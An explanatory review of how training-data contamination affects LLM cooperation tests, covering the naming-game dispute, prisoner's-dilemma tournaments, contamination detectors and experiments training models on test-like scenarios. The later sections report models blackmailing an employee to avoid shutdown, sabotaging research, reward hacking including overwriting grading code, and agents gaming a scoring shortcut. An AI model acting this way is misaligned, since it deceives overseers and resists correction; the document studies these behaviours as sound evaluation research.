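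Some informal evidence of this comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many papers discuss the finding that people often reject low offers even though it costs them money. In early 2024, the researchers whose naming-game study is described below asked several models how they had chosen their moves in this game, and most replied that they had relied on the existing literature. The researchers did not run these tests systematically, and a model's account of its own choices may be wrong.

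Scoring rules can greatly affect a model's cooperation score when a game has more than two options. In the traveler's dilemma, *The Memory Curse* counts only an answer of 5 as cooperation, so a model that learned this rule and moved from 4 to 5 would go from zero to 100 percent with almost no change in behavior. This could happen without any intent to score well. If the training text repeatedly presents one answer as what a well-behaved AI model chooses, that answer becomes a more likely continuation of any prompt that resembles the test. This is an inference from how models learn. The closest human parallel is the ten-minute explanation of scoring criteria that raised people's scores on a situational judgment test.

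### The dispute over the naming game

The fullest argument about whether models play from memory concerns a coordination game, where both players gain by making the same choice and neither has a reason to exploit the other. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play the naming game. Software pairs two models at random, and each picks an option from a list. If the choices match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each model sees only its own past rounds, but whole populations ended up agreeing on one option, which Ashery and colleagues describe as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

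Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the simulation's code cut a model's list of options down to the last one that had produced a match, which by itself made agreement more likely. Their more important objection was that the models had probably been trained on the literature about such games and might simply be reproducing its results. An observer who sees only the models' choices could not tell whether they were.

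To test what the models knew about the game, the researchers described it to 14 of them and asked each one ten times what existing theory it resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less able to predict the global outcome, though many did. GPT-4.1 compared the setup to the formation of social conventions but did not call it a naming game.

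Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options, for example with unusual characters, would hide the game's structure. They suggest that either strict control over the training data or a game so new that no model can have seen it might solve the problem, but it is hard to make such a new game that also interests social scientists. They also point out that people absorb research in the same way. Economics students, for instance, are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

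In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers also asked the models whether the opponent was one player or a whole population. Every model they tested assumed a single opponent. A model with that belief would stick with whichever option worked first. But in a population, different pairs succeed with different options, so if everyone stuck with their first success, the group would stay divided. The move the models had named as best therefore can't explain the group's later agreement.

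Other results from the original study are also hard to explain if the models were following a memorized script. Small groups of agents that always chose the same option could overturn an established convention, though models that knew the standard advice should have kept to the convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B switched conventions even without such a group.

This is a good answer to the claim that the populations were reproducing a known outcome, but each model may still have taken its local rule, to repeat what worked, from published work. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility but note that the rule is also a natural conclusion from the prompt. The interviews cannot settle the matter because a model that had never been trained on text about coordination games could work out from the payoffs that it should repeat a successful choice, and would give the same answer.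 The question about existing theories also prompted the models to look for a resemblance that may have played no part in their choice of moves. Methods that only establish what a model has seen have the same limit.

To show that a model's play depends on its knowledge of published games, an experimenter has to change that knowledge, or the cue that triggers it, while keeping the payoffs fixed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos come close to this by changing the prompt.

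The defense is also of little help to anyone designing a cooperation test. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game because its options are interchangeable, so a model could not have learned from the literature which one to pick. They contrast it with games that have a clearly optimal strategy or a well-known human result, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

### Whether stated reasons shape the moves

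If models draw on their training data, the reasons they give for their moves might show it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic met classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The models wrote a short explanation before each move, nearly 32,000 in total. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, because cooperating benefits a player only if the players are likely to meet again.

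The models' moves were closely related to the reasons they gave. Gemini often calculated how long the match would last in its explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when the chance of the match ending was 10 percent, but in only 2 percent when the chance was 75 percent. GPT-4o mini mentioned the match's length less often and cooperated in 96 percent of its moves even in the shortest matches. After an opponent had defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76 percent of the time if they considered the opponent's strategy in their explanation, and never if they didn't.

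One mistake is especially informative. In the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, Gemini once wrote that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.3 rounds. It went on to cite the success of tit-for-tat in repeated games and cooperated. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, with 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection:

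| Expected length | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 |
| 1.33 rounds | 1.33 × 3 = 4 | 5 + 0.33 × 1 = 5.33 |

Gemini cooperated, which would have been the better move in the match it described but was the worse one in the match it was playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning shaped the decision. Gemini's reasoning for the move also included a published finding.

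Still, most of this evidence is correlational. An explanation for retaliating will almost always mention what the opponent did, so part of the link between reasons and moves comes from how the researchers classified the explanations. A stronger test would alter the written reasoning and see whether the move changed. The tournaments do show that training on the literature doesn't determine how a model plays. The Google and OpenAI models were very likely trained on much the same work on the prisoner's dilemma, yet they played in almost exactly opposite ways in the shortest matches.

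### How much exposure can add to a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to expose a model deliberately. *LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) did this with coding tasks. The tasks did not involve cooperation, but the design is useful for any kind of test.

Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks in two programming languages. Each one shows a meaningless code and four possible values, and only a private list links the code to the correct value. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it should be right 25 percent of the time. Singh then trained two adapters for each model and language. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behavior and leaves the original weights alone. One adapter learned the answers to half of the tasks, and its twin learned the answers to the other half. The effect of exposure on a task is then

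effect = accuracy of the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy of the adapter that did not

averaged over all tasks. Since both figures come from the same task, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. Both adapters also had the same amount of training.

| Model and language | Unexposed (%) | Exposed (%) | Gain (points) | Gain when paraphrased | Gain with fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
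| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations, by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced the gains. The gains also remained when Singh changed the tasks' structure by renaming all the tables and columns or the input fields, though two of the four shrank by about half or more. But that version kept the code and its correct value, so a model could still look up the memorized answer. A new social dilemma with different payoffs would have no such code. The result shows that rewording a leaked item offers little protection, but not that exposure to one game affects play in another.

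The gains are modest considering how intensive the training was. If a model remembers the answer to a share r of the tasks and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

r + (1 − r) / 4

and the gain over guessing is 0.75r. A gain of 10.7 points means that the model remembered about 14 percent of the answers, and a gain of 3.2 points about 4 percent, although every training record had appeared 32 times. Finding an item in the training data therefore says little about how far it moved the score.

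These figures can't be used to correct cooperation scores. A prisoner's dilemma has no hidden answer and no natural chance level, and Singh's adapters imitate exposure late in training, whereas models are exposed to most writing about games during pretraining. But a researcher could adapt the design by inventing several hundred dilemmas, writing articles about how players behaved in them, and training one adapter on the articles about half of the games and an otherwise identical adapter on the rest. The difference in cooperation rates would show the size of the effect and its direction, which is hard to predict for a cooperation test.

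### Whether contamination raises cooperation at all

Published games can lower a model's cooperation score, whereas leaked answers can hardly lower an exam score. The standard textbook answer to a single-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so a model that recognizes the game and repeats what it has read would look less cooperative than it is.

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, which fits this idea. Even a version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning step by step defected. Only a few explanations mentioned trust or the common good, all from the version that did reason. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models tested, often cooperated. It did so about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game. It sometimes identified the option that was always better for it but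 still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable".

But contamination isn't needed to explain these results. A model that had never seen the prisoner's dilemma should also defect if it followed the instruction to maximize its own points and could compare the game's four payoffs. The models did best at the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it appears often in training text. Separating the two explanations would require comparing famous dilemmas with newly invented ones of equal difficulty.

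Some models cooperate even though their training data surely included the textbook advice to defect. In *The Memory Curse*, two Llama models cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning, however much of the game's history they were shown.

The literature on repeated games, by contrast, supports cooperation. Its best-known lesson is that tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating, did well in tournaments. On a scale from universal defection (0 percent) to universal cooperation (100 percent), the average payoff rose from 7 to 59 percent when Tewolde and colleagues let players meet repeatedly. This rise may again reflect sound reasoning about the new incentives, but a model that merely repeated textbook advice would also cooperate more.

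The two effects can cancel out. Suppose half of a test's games are single-round and half are repeated. Before exposure, a model cooperates in 40 percent of the single-round decisions and 60 percent of the repeated ones. After exposure, it follows the textbooks more closely, and the rates are 10 and 90 percent. The overall score is 50 percent both times, although each rate has changed by 30 points. A tester who reports only the average would conclude that contamination had no effect. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this error.

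### When absorbed text changes real behavior

Text that a model absorbs in training can change its behavior more generally, not just its test score as assumed so far. When it does, the change in score may be accurate.

In 2025, Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. The researchers generated two large collections of documents about a fictional Claude, which often hacks its rewards in one collection and never does in the other. The documents discuss this behavior but contain no demonstrations of it. The researchers continued pretraining several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that resembled ordinary work, such as writing a product review from a specification, and counted how often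 the models cheated.

| Model | No documents | "Claude often hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Training on text about a behavior was enough to make it more or less common, although one mid-sized model did not cheat more after the first collection and the smallest did not cheat less after the second. Realistic post-training weakened the effects considerably. It almost eliminated the increase in the most harmful behaviors, such as overwriting the code that graded the model's work, but some smaller effects remained. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text on a single topic than a model would normally encounter.

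In a later experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added documents about AI systems, about 1 percent of the training text. They then asked the models to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had based the documents on some of these scenarios and held back the others, so the two sets are like known and new games.

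| Documents added | Misaligned choices, known scenarios | Misaligned choices, fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| About well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| About misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 points on the known scenarios and 34 on the fresh ones, a transfer of 0.94. The much smaller effect of documents about misaligned AI did not transfer. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action less often, in 9 percent of the known scenarios compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents.

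Neither experiment measured cooperation, and choosing between two listed answers is still quite different from acting in deployment. But if writing about cooperative AI has a similar effect, a model trained on a lot of it may really cooperate more, at least until post-training weakens the effect. In that case, evidence that a model was trained on text about a test would not prove that its score is inflated. Filtering such writing out of the training data to get a cleaner score might even make the model less cooperative in use.

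## How to check whether a model already knows the test

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually has to judge from a model's answers whether it already knows a game. The simplest checks take only a few questions. Others require rewriting the games and playing them many times, and the most demanding require the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. These checks can detect knowledge of the test, but they don't establish whether that knowledge has inflated the score, because exposure can also lower a cooperation rate or change the model's deployed behavior along with the rate.

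### Asking the model what it recognizes

The first check is to show the model a game's instructions and ask for the game's name, the best move and the usual result. Barrie and Törnberg questioned models about the naming game this way. The questions belong in a separate conversation from the game itself, because a prompt that names the game can change the model's moves.

Identifying the prisoner's dilemma shows only that a model has read about the game, which almost everyone would already assume. A more informative check is to ask for a result that nobody could work out from the rules, such as the exact cooperation rate in the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison. If the model gives the right figure, its training text probably described that experiment.

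Even then, the model may not play from memory. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 open-weight models through five kinds of experiment, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In a separate session, the models tried to name each experiment from its instructions, but their answers did not predict how they played.

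A wrong answer does not show that a game is unfamiliar, either. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the researchers disguised tic-tac-toe as other games with the same structure, including one based on a magic square of numbers. Models often identified the hidden game from the rules alone, and they played about as well as before. The researchers counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. They treat that count as a minimum, since a model can recognize a game without naming it.

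### Testing recall of the wording and the scoring

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) developed a more systematic set of questions in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They tested 21 models on four popular psychological questionnaires, which measure personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits. Like a cooperation test, these questionnaires have no correct answers, only scoring rules that turn each choice into a measure of a trait.

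| Task | Average of 21 models | Comparison figure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number (similarity to the real text) | 0.31 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait | 0.56 |
| Fill in an item's most important word (share correct) | 0.39 | No reliable figure | 0.79 |
| Match each item to the trait it measures (accuracy score, maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits | 1.00 |
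| State how many points each answer earns (mean error) | 0.44 | 1.60 for random answers on a five-point scale | 0.01 |
| Pick the answer that earns a requested score (mean error) | 0.45 | 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale | 0.10 |

The averages give little sign that the models had memorized the text. Han and colleagues got the comparison figure in the first row by measuring how closely a general definition of a trait resembles the items about it. The average model scored no higher than that figure, so it could have reached its score without knowing any item's wording. GPT-5 scored much higher, which suggests that it remembered at least some of the items.

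The high scores for matching items to traits are harder to interpret. One item begins "I see myself as someone who" and ends with "reserved". Anyone who understands that word can tell that the item concerns extraversion, even without having seen the questionnaire. Understanding it is also enough to get a requested score, because a person who wants to appear introverted can agree with the item. Han and colleagues treat success on these tasks as contamination, but they compare it with random guessing, and beating that shows only that a model understands the question. A better comparison would use newly written items about the same traits. If a model matched those to traits equally well, comprehension would explain the result.

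The differences between models also suggest that hitting a requested score depends on understanding the items and little on remembering them. Qwen3 235B filled in 18 percent of the missing words, the lowest share of any model, yet it missed the requested scores by 0.12 points on average, almost as little as GPT-5. GPT-4o filled in 40 percent and missed by 0.77 points.

Filling in missing words comes closer to testing memory, but a model can sometimes guess the word from the rest of the sentence. Han and colleagues had no model that they knew to be uncontaminated, so they used the models' 10th-percentile score as a rough reference point. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 depending on the questionnaire. They warn that even the models below it may have seen some of the items.

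Almost any capable model could also reach a cooperation rate on request, which shows that the score would be easy to tune, but not that anyone has tuned it. To check whether a model remembers a test, the tester should ask about arbitrary details. In the most common version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, but in Gao and Raffo's version it earns 4. If the tester removes that number from the prompt and the model fills in 4, it may have seen this experiment. If it fills in 5, that shows only that it knows the standard game. One number could be a lucky guess, so the tester needs several details.

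### Changing the game one feature at a time

The next step is to change the game and see whether the model's play changes with it. Changing one feature at a time shows which one matters. Bin Tareaf used four versions of each game:

1. The published form.
2. A new story and new labels, with the same payoffs.
3. A new surface and shifted numbers.
4. New payoffs that make the published result unprofitable.

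Reversing the incentives is especially useful because a player who follows the payoffs should then move differently from one who follows the literature. Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma was a harmony game, in which cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of the final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, when the other player can no longer retaliate, but they would have no reason to in the altered game. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this last-round defection, which looks like a remembered pattern.

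The tester also has to choose decisions where a model that remembers the published game would act differently from one that follows the payoffs. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of a possible 100. A player who follows the payoffs should reject anything below 40, while people in the published game tend to reject offers below about a third of the sum. Only offers between roughly 30 and 40 points can therefore distinguish the two. At first each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range.

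Bin Tareaf therefore presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, where refusing earned 40. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its cutoff was close to the human one, as if it had learned the figure from the literature. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, so it was apparently not responding to the payoffs at all. An average rejection rate would not have distinguished this from repeating the textbook answer.

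Swapping the rows of the payoff table, for example, or adding the same number to every payoff should make no difference to a player who works from the payoffs. Nie and colleagues used checks like these to test models they had trained on random zero-sum games. The models' errors stayed below 0.06, where zero means perfectly consistent play.

But a model can fail such a check for reasons other than memorization. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a prisoner's dilemma where the goal was to keep their penalties low. Models that did relatively well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. When the researchers also divided the penalties by ten, Claude 3.5 Haiku's play changed because it apparently misread the units and tried to get the highest penalties.

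### Why a drop may be a false alarm

Cooperation rates can move by 25 percentage points after changes that carry no information about the game. So if a model cooperates in 80 percent of decisions on a published game and 55 percent after the tester rewords it, the drop alone doesn't show that the model had memorized the published version.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. Their work extends *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Each prompt described a persona for the model to play, a strategic player who wants a high payoff. The researchers wrote the persona in three formats meant to have the same content. They also varied how they described the game and presented the history of moves. The table gives the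 largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph and 23.0 percent when it was a descriptive list. With 30 runs per version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 62 to 88 percentage points. Both of Gemini's smaller differences could be due to chance.

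Part of the effect came from the models' responses to each other. A model that defects once can provoke its partner into defecting too, and the difference grows over the rounds. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points, about a third as much. DeepSeek was an exception, since the change affected it slightly less when it played itself. A tester who wants to know how a rewording affects one model should generally use fixed opponents.

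In Bin Tareaf's audit, changes in form alone, such as presenting the history as a story instead of a table, significantly altered behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content did so in 56 of 111. But listing the two options in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in a Llama 3.1 model. A tester can't tell in advance which changes in form will affect behavior.

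Rewording a game can also change its content. Ye and colleagues treat a moral description of the game as a change in presentation, while Bin Tareaf counts it as a change in content because it relabels the options as acting fairly and exploiting. Bin Tareaf's classification seems better for checking whether a model already knows the test, because a model that responds to the word "exploiting" may be using relevant information.

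The remedy is to apply the same rewording to fresh games, which the model cannot have memorized. The drop on the fresh games estimates the effect of the rewording itself, and only the additional drop on the published games could be due to memory:

memory effect = (known original − known reworded) − (fresh original − fresh reworded)

If the same rewording lowers the result from 80 to 55 percent on the published games and from 70 to 50 percent on the fresh ones, the estimated effect of memorization is 25 − 20 = 5 percentage points. Without the fresh games, the tester would attribute all 25 points to memorization.

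Such an estimate needs a lot of data because it combines four uncertain rates. With 400 independent decisions behind each rate, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true effect could easily be zero when the measured effect is 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 1,300 decisions per rate. Rounds of the same match are not independent, so a ten-round match counts for fewer than ten decisions. The two sets of games should also have similar cooperation rates to begin with, or the subtraction can give a misleading result.

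Neither Bin Tareaf nor Ye and colleagues applied their rewordings to newly invented dilemmas, so their results show the size of the false-alarm problem but do not measure memorization. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) predicts that models will play famous games differently from games missing from their training data. Teo proposes rewording as one of four tests but reports no experiments. Singh's coding study is closer to what is needed because it compared exposed and unexposed versions of the same model.

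### Mistakes in running the games

An error in the software that runs a game can also look like a finding about the model. In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected 1,855 games played by seven models. They later checked their first published results against the models' raw replies and withdrew several of those results in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

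Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned an empty reply, which the software recorded as a defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 decisions, or 78 percent.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model cooperates in a share c of its real replies, and a share e of its replies are empty, the recorded cooperation rate is

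(1 − e) × c

With c = 0.90 and e = 0.78, a highly cooperative model appears to cooperate only 20 percent of the time. Across all seven models, the recorded cooperation rate fell to 0.76 in later rounds, while the rate among real replies stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The first version of the paper had described Kimi K2's defections as strategically timed. Kimi K2 had also won every comparison with the cooperative models, because a model that always defects earns more than a partner that keeps cooperating.

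The default was even more misleading in an auction game, where the software replaced unusable replies with the theoretically best bid, so a model that gave no usable answer seemed to bid perfectly.

Another error in the same study could have been mistaken for strong evidence of memorization. In a bluffing game, the first analysis found that two models never bluffed once the researchers reworded the instructions. The analysis software had looked for the game's history in a field missing from the new records and reported the missing data as zero. After the correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under every wording when it held a low number, and GPT-4o-mini went from 8 percent to between 65 and 67 percent. This increase is still ambiguous, because only the original instructions used the word "bluff".

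Bin Tareaf made a similar mistake with the naming game. Six models agreed on a name as early as the software could detect agreement, and seemed to be reproducing a published result instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name on the list. When each agent got its own random order, five of the six models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50. They still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for certain names, but they had also negotiated to some extent.

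Empty replies are a particular danger in a rewording check. In the tic-tac-toe study, models appeared to reason more when the disguise was harder to interpret. If a reworded dilemma has the same effect, more replies will hit the length limit and come back empty, the software will record them as defections, and cooperation will seem to depend on the familiar wording. Testers should report the share of invalid replies separately for each version of a game and count a move only if it appears in the raw reply. Dropping invalid replies is better than inventing moves for them, but it can also bias the result if a model gives them most often on difficult decisions.

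### Statistical detectors

If a tester can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token, as with open-weight models, statistical methods can look for traces of training. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call their method CoDeC. It works on a whole set of items:

1. Measure how probable the model finds the text of one item.
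2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Note whether the first item became less probable.
4. Repeat this for every item.

The score is the share of items that became less probable:

CoDeC score = items that became less probable / all items

An extra example usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text by showing the style and format. A model trained on the text has already learned these, so the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized.

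Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data. When comparing one dataset the model had trained on with one it had not, CoDeC scored the first higher 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 90 percent for three older methods. The researchers treat a score above 80 percent as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 percent, but some reached 60, partly because their items were so varied that the extra example acted as noise. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

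A high score doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. When the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had never seen. A model trained on a developer's own imitations of a cooperation test could produce the same result. This is partly an advantage for judging contamination, because training on close variants of the items counts as contamination too.

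CoDeC is poorly suited to cooperation tests. It needs about 100 items for a stable score, and a test may contain only ten games. Generating 100 prompts from ten templates would produce many near-duplicates, which can distort the score. CoDeC also examines the text of the prompts, so it could miss a model that was trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma but never on those prompts.

Exposure during post-training can be even harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good results instead of training the model to reproduce a particular text, so the text need not become more probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing at this kind of exposure. Their alternative, Self-Critique, prompts a model to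 solve a problem and then solve it a different way, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on a way of solving the problem that earned rewards in training.

Self-Critique clearly outperformed the older methods, but Tao and colleagues tested it on mathematics and logic problems. In a social dilemma, a model with a stable preference for cooperating might give the same reasons twice without having trained on the game. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for contamination in a model's internal layers. It also outperformed detectors that rely on a model's output, again on models trained for reasoning. A tester who finds nothing with an ordinary detector therefore cannot rule out that the developer trained the model with rewards from these games or similar ones.

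### What each check can establish

| Check | What a positive result supports | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the game and predicting results | The model has read about this kind of game | That it plays from memory |
| Recalling wording or arbitrary details | The model has seen this test or a description of it | That this changed its score |
| Matching items to traits and stating the scoring | The model understands what the test rewards | That it learned this from the test |
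| Hitting a requested score | The score is easy to steer | That anyone has steered it |
| Changing names and story | Play depends on the wording | Memorization, unless the same change has less effect on fresh games |
| Changing payoffs so that the usual result loses points | The model isn't following the payoffs | Whether the cause is memory, habit or misunderstanding, unless its errors match the published result |
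| CoDeC and similar detectors | The model trained on the items or closely related text | Which items it saw, or how much they changed its cooperation rate |
| Self-Critique and internal-layer checks | Rewards in training may have involved these items | Contamination of a cooperation test, until someone validates the methods on social dilemmas |

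## What happens when developers train on scenarios like the test

A developer who knows roughly what a test looks like can write thousands of similar scenarios and train the model to respond well to them. This training may or may not improve the model's behavior in other situations. The most informative experiment on this so far concerns blackmail and sabotage, so it provides only indirect evidence about cooperation.

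### Anthropic's attempt to train away blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this.

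The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in three sets of honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The sets involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments on training data started from Claude Sonnet 4. It was pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so its pretraining data could not have included accounts of the test.

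The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of new scenarios that closely resembled the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

Next, they improved the answers by adding an instruction while generating them, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within society's rules, and deleting it before training. The AI in the transcripts still did the right thing, but now it tended to explain its ethical reasons. This reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent.

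Finally, they tried conversations that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect at a power company asks whether to relax a rule that requires human approval for automated defenses.

| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI resists | 30 | 15% |
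| Test-like scenarios, AI resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The researchers also compared the models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like data did not reduce misbehavior on that assessment, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared.

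Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the released models differ in many other ways.

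Choosing unfamiliar scenarios was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers don't fully understand why their methods work. They also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, and picking the best performer can make a result look better than it is.

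It isn't clear how well this carries over to cooperation. Blackmail is wrong in almost any setting, so a developer can want training against it to spread as widely as possible. But cooperation is sometimes wrong, since a model that bargains for a client should turn down a bad deal, and one that sets prices should not collude with a competitor's model. Training that carried over to every setting could make models more cooperative in those situations too.

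### Narrow fixes and gains that transfer

Training may be a narrow fix that changes behavior only in situations resembling the training data, or it may transfer and improve behavior in other situations too. The score on the familiar test can't distinguish the two, since Sonnet 4 reached about 1 percent either way. Improvement on a measure that doesn't resemble the training data and wasn't used to guide the training is better evidence of transfer.

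Whether a test can measure transfer depends on the training data. The low rate of the model trained on advice was already some evidence of transfer, because the honeypots were a new kind of situation for it, but the same rate was not evidence of transfer for the model trained on imitation honeypots. Anyone judging a reported cooperation score should therefore also ask what the developer trained on.

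Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on scenarios like the test when the problem is limited, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They advise against it when the test is a proxy for a much broader failing. Cooperation tests are usually proxies of this kind.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives a clear example of a narrow fix on a cooperation task. Two agents each choose from a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. An agent that does so loses 0.10 points and the chance to earn 0.35 points on its own task, and can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents pick their best safe option.

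Malenfant used an optimization program to improve the instructions for a model called Muse Spark 1.1. The program has the model review its past games and scores and propose better instructions, without changing the model's weights. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the rate at which agents paid to help each other fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

They had found a shortcut. In these games, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, so an agent could avoid it without any help. The scoring made this attractive. An agent earns 0.15 points for its own correct choice and 0.50 if the team succeeds, so the average scores per agent are

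both help and choose correctly: 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55

both skip helping, do their own task and choose correctly: 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00

Malenfant then kept the optimized instructions and changed the games. Team success fell to 12.5 percent when an option's value was no longer related to its safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. Paying for the information would still have worked in both versions.

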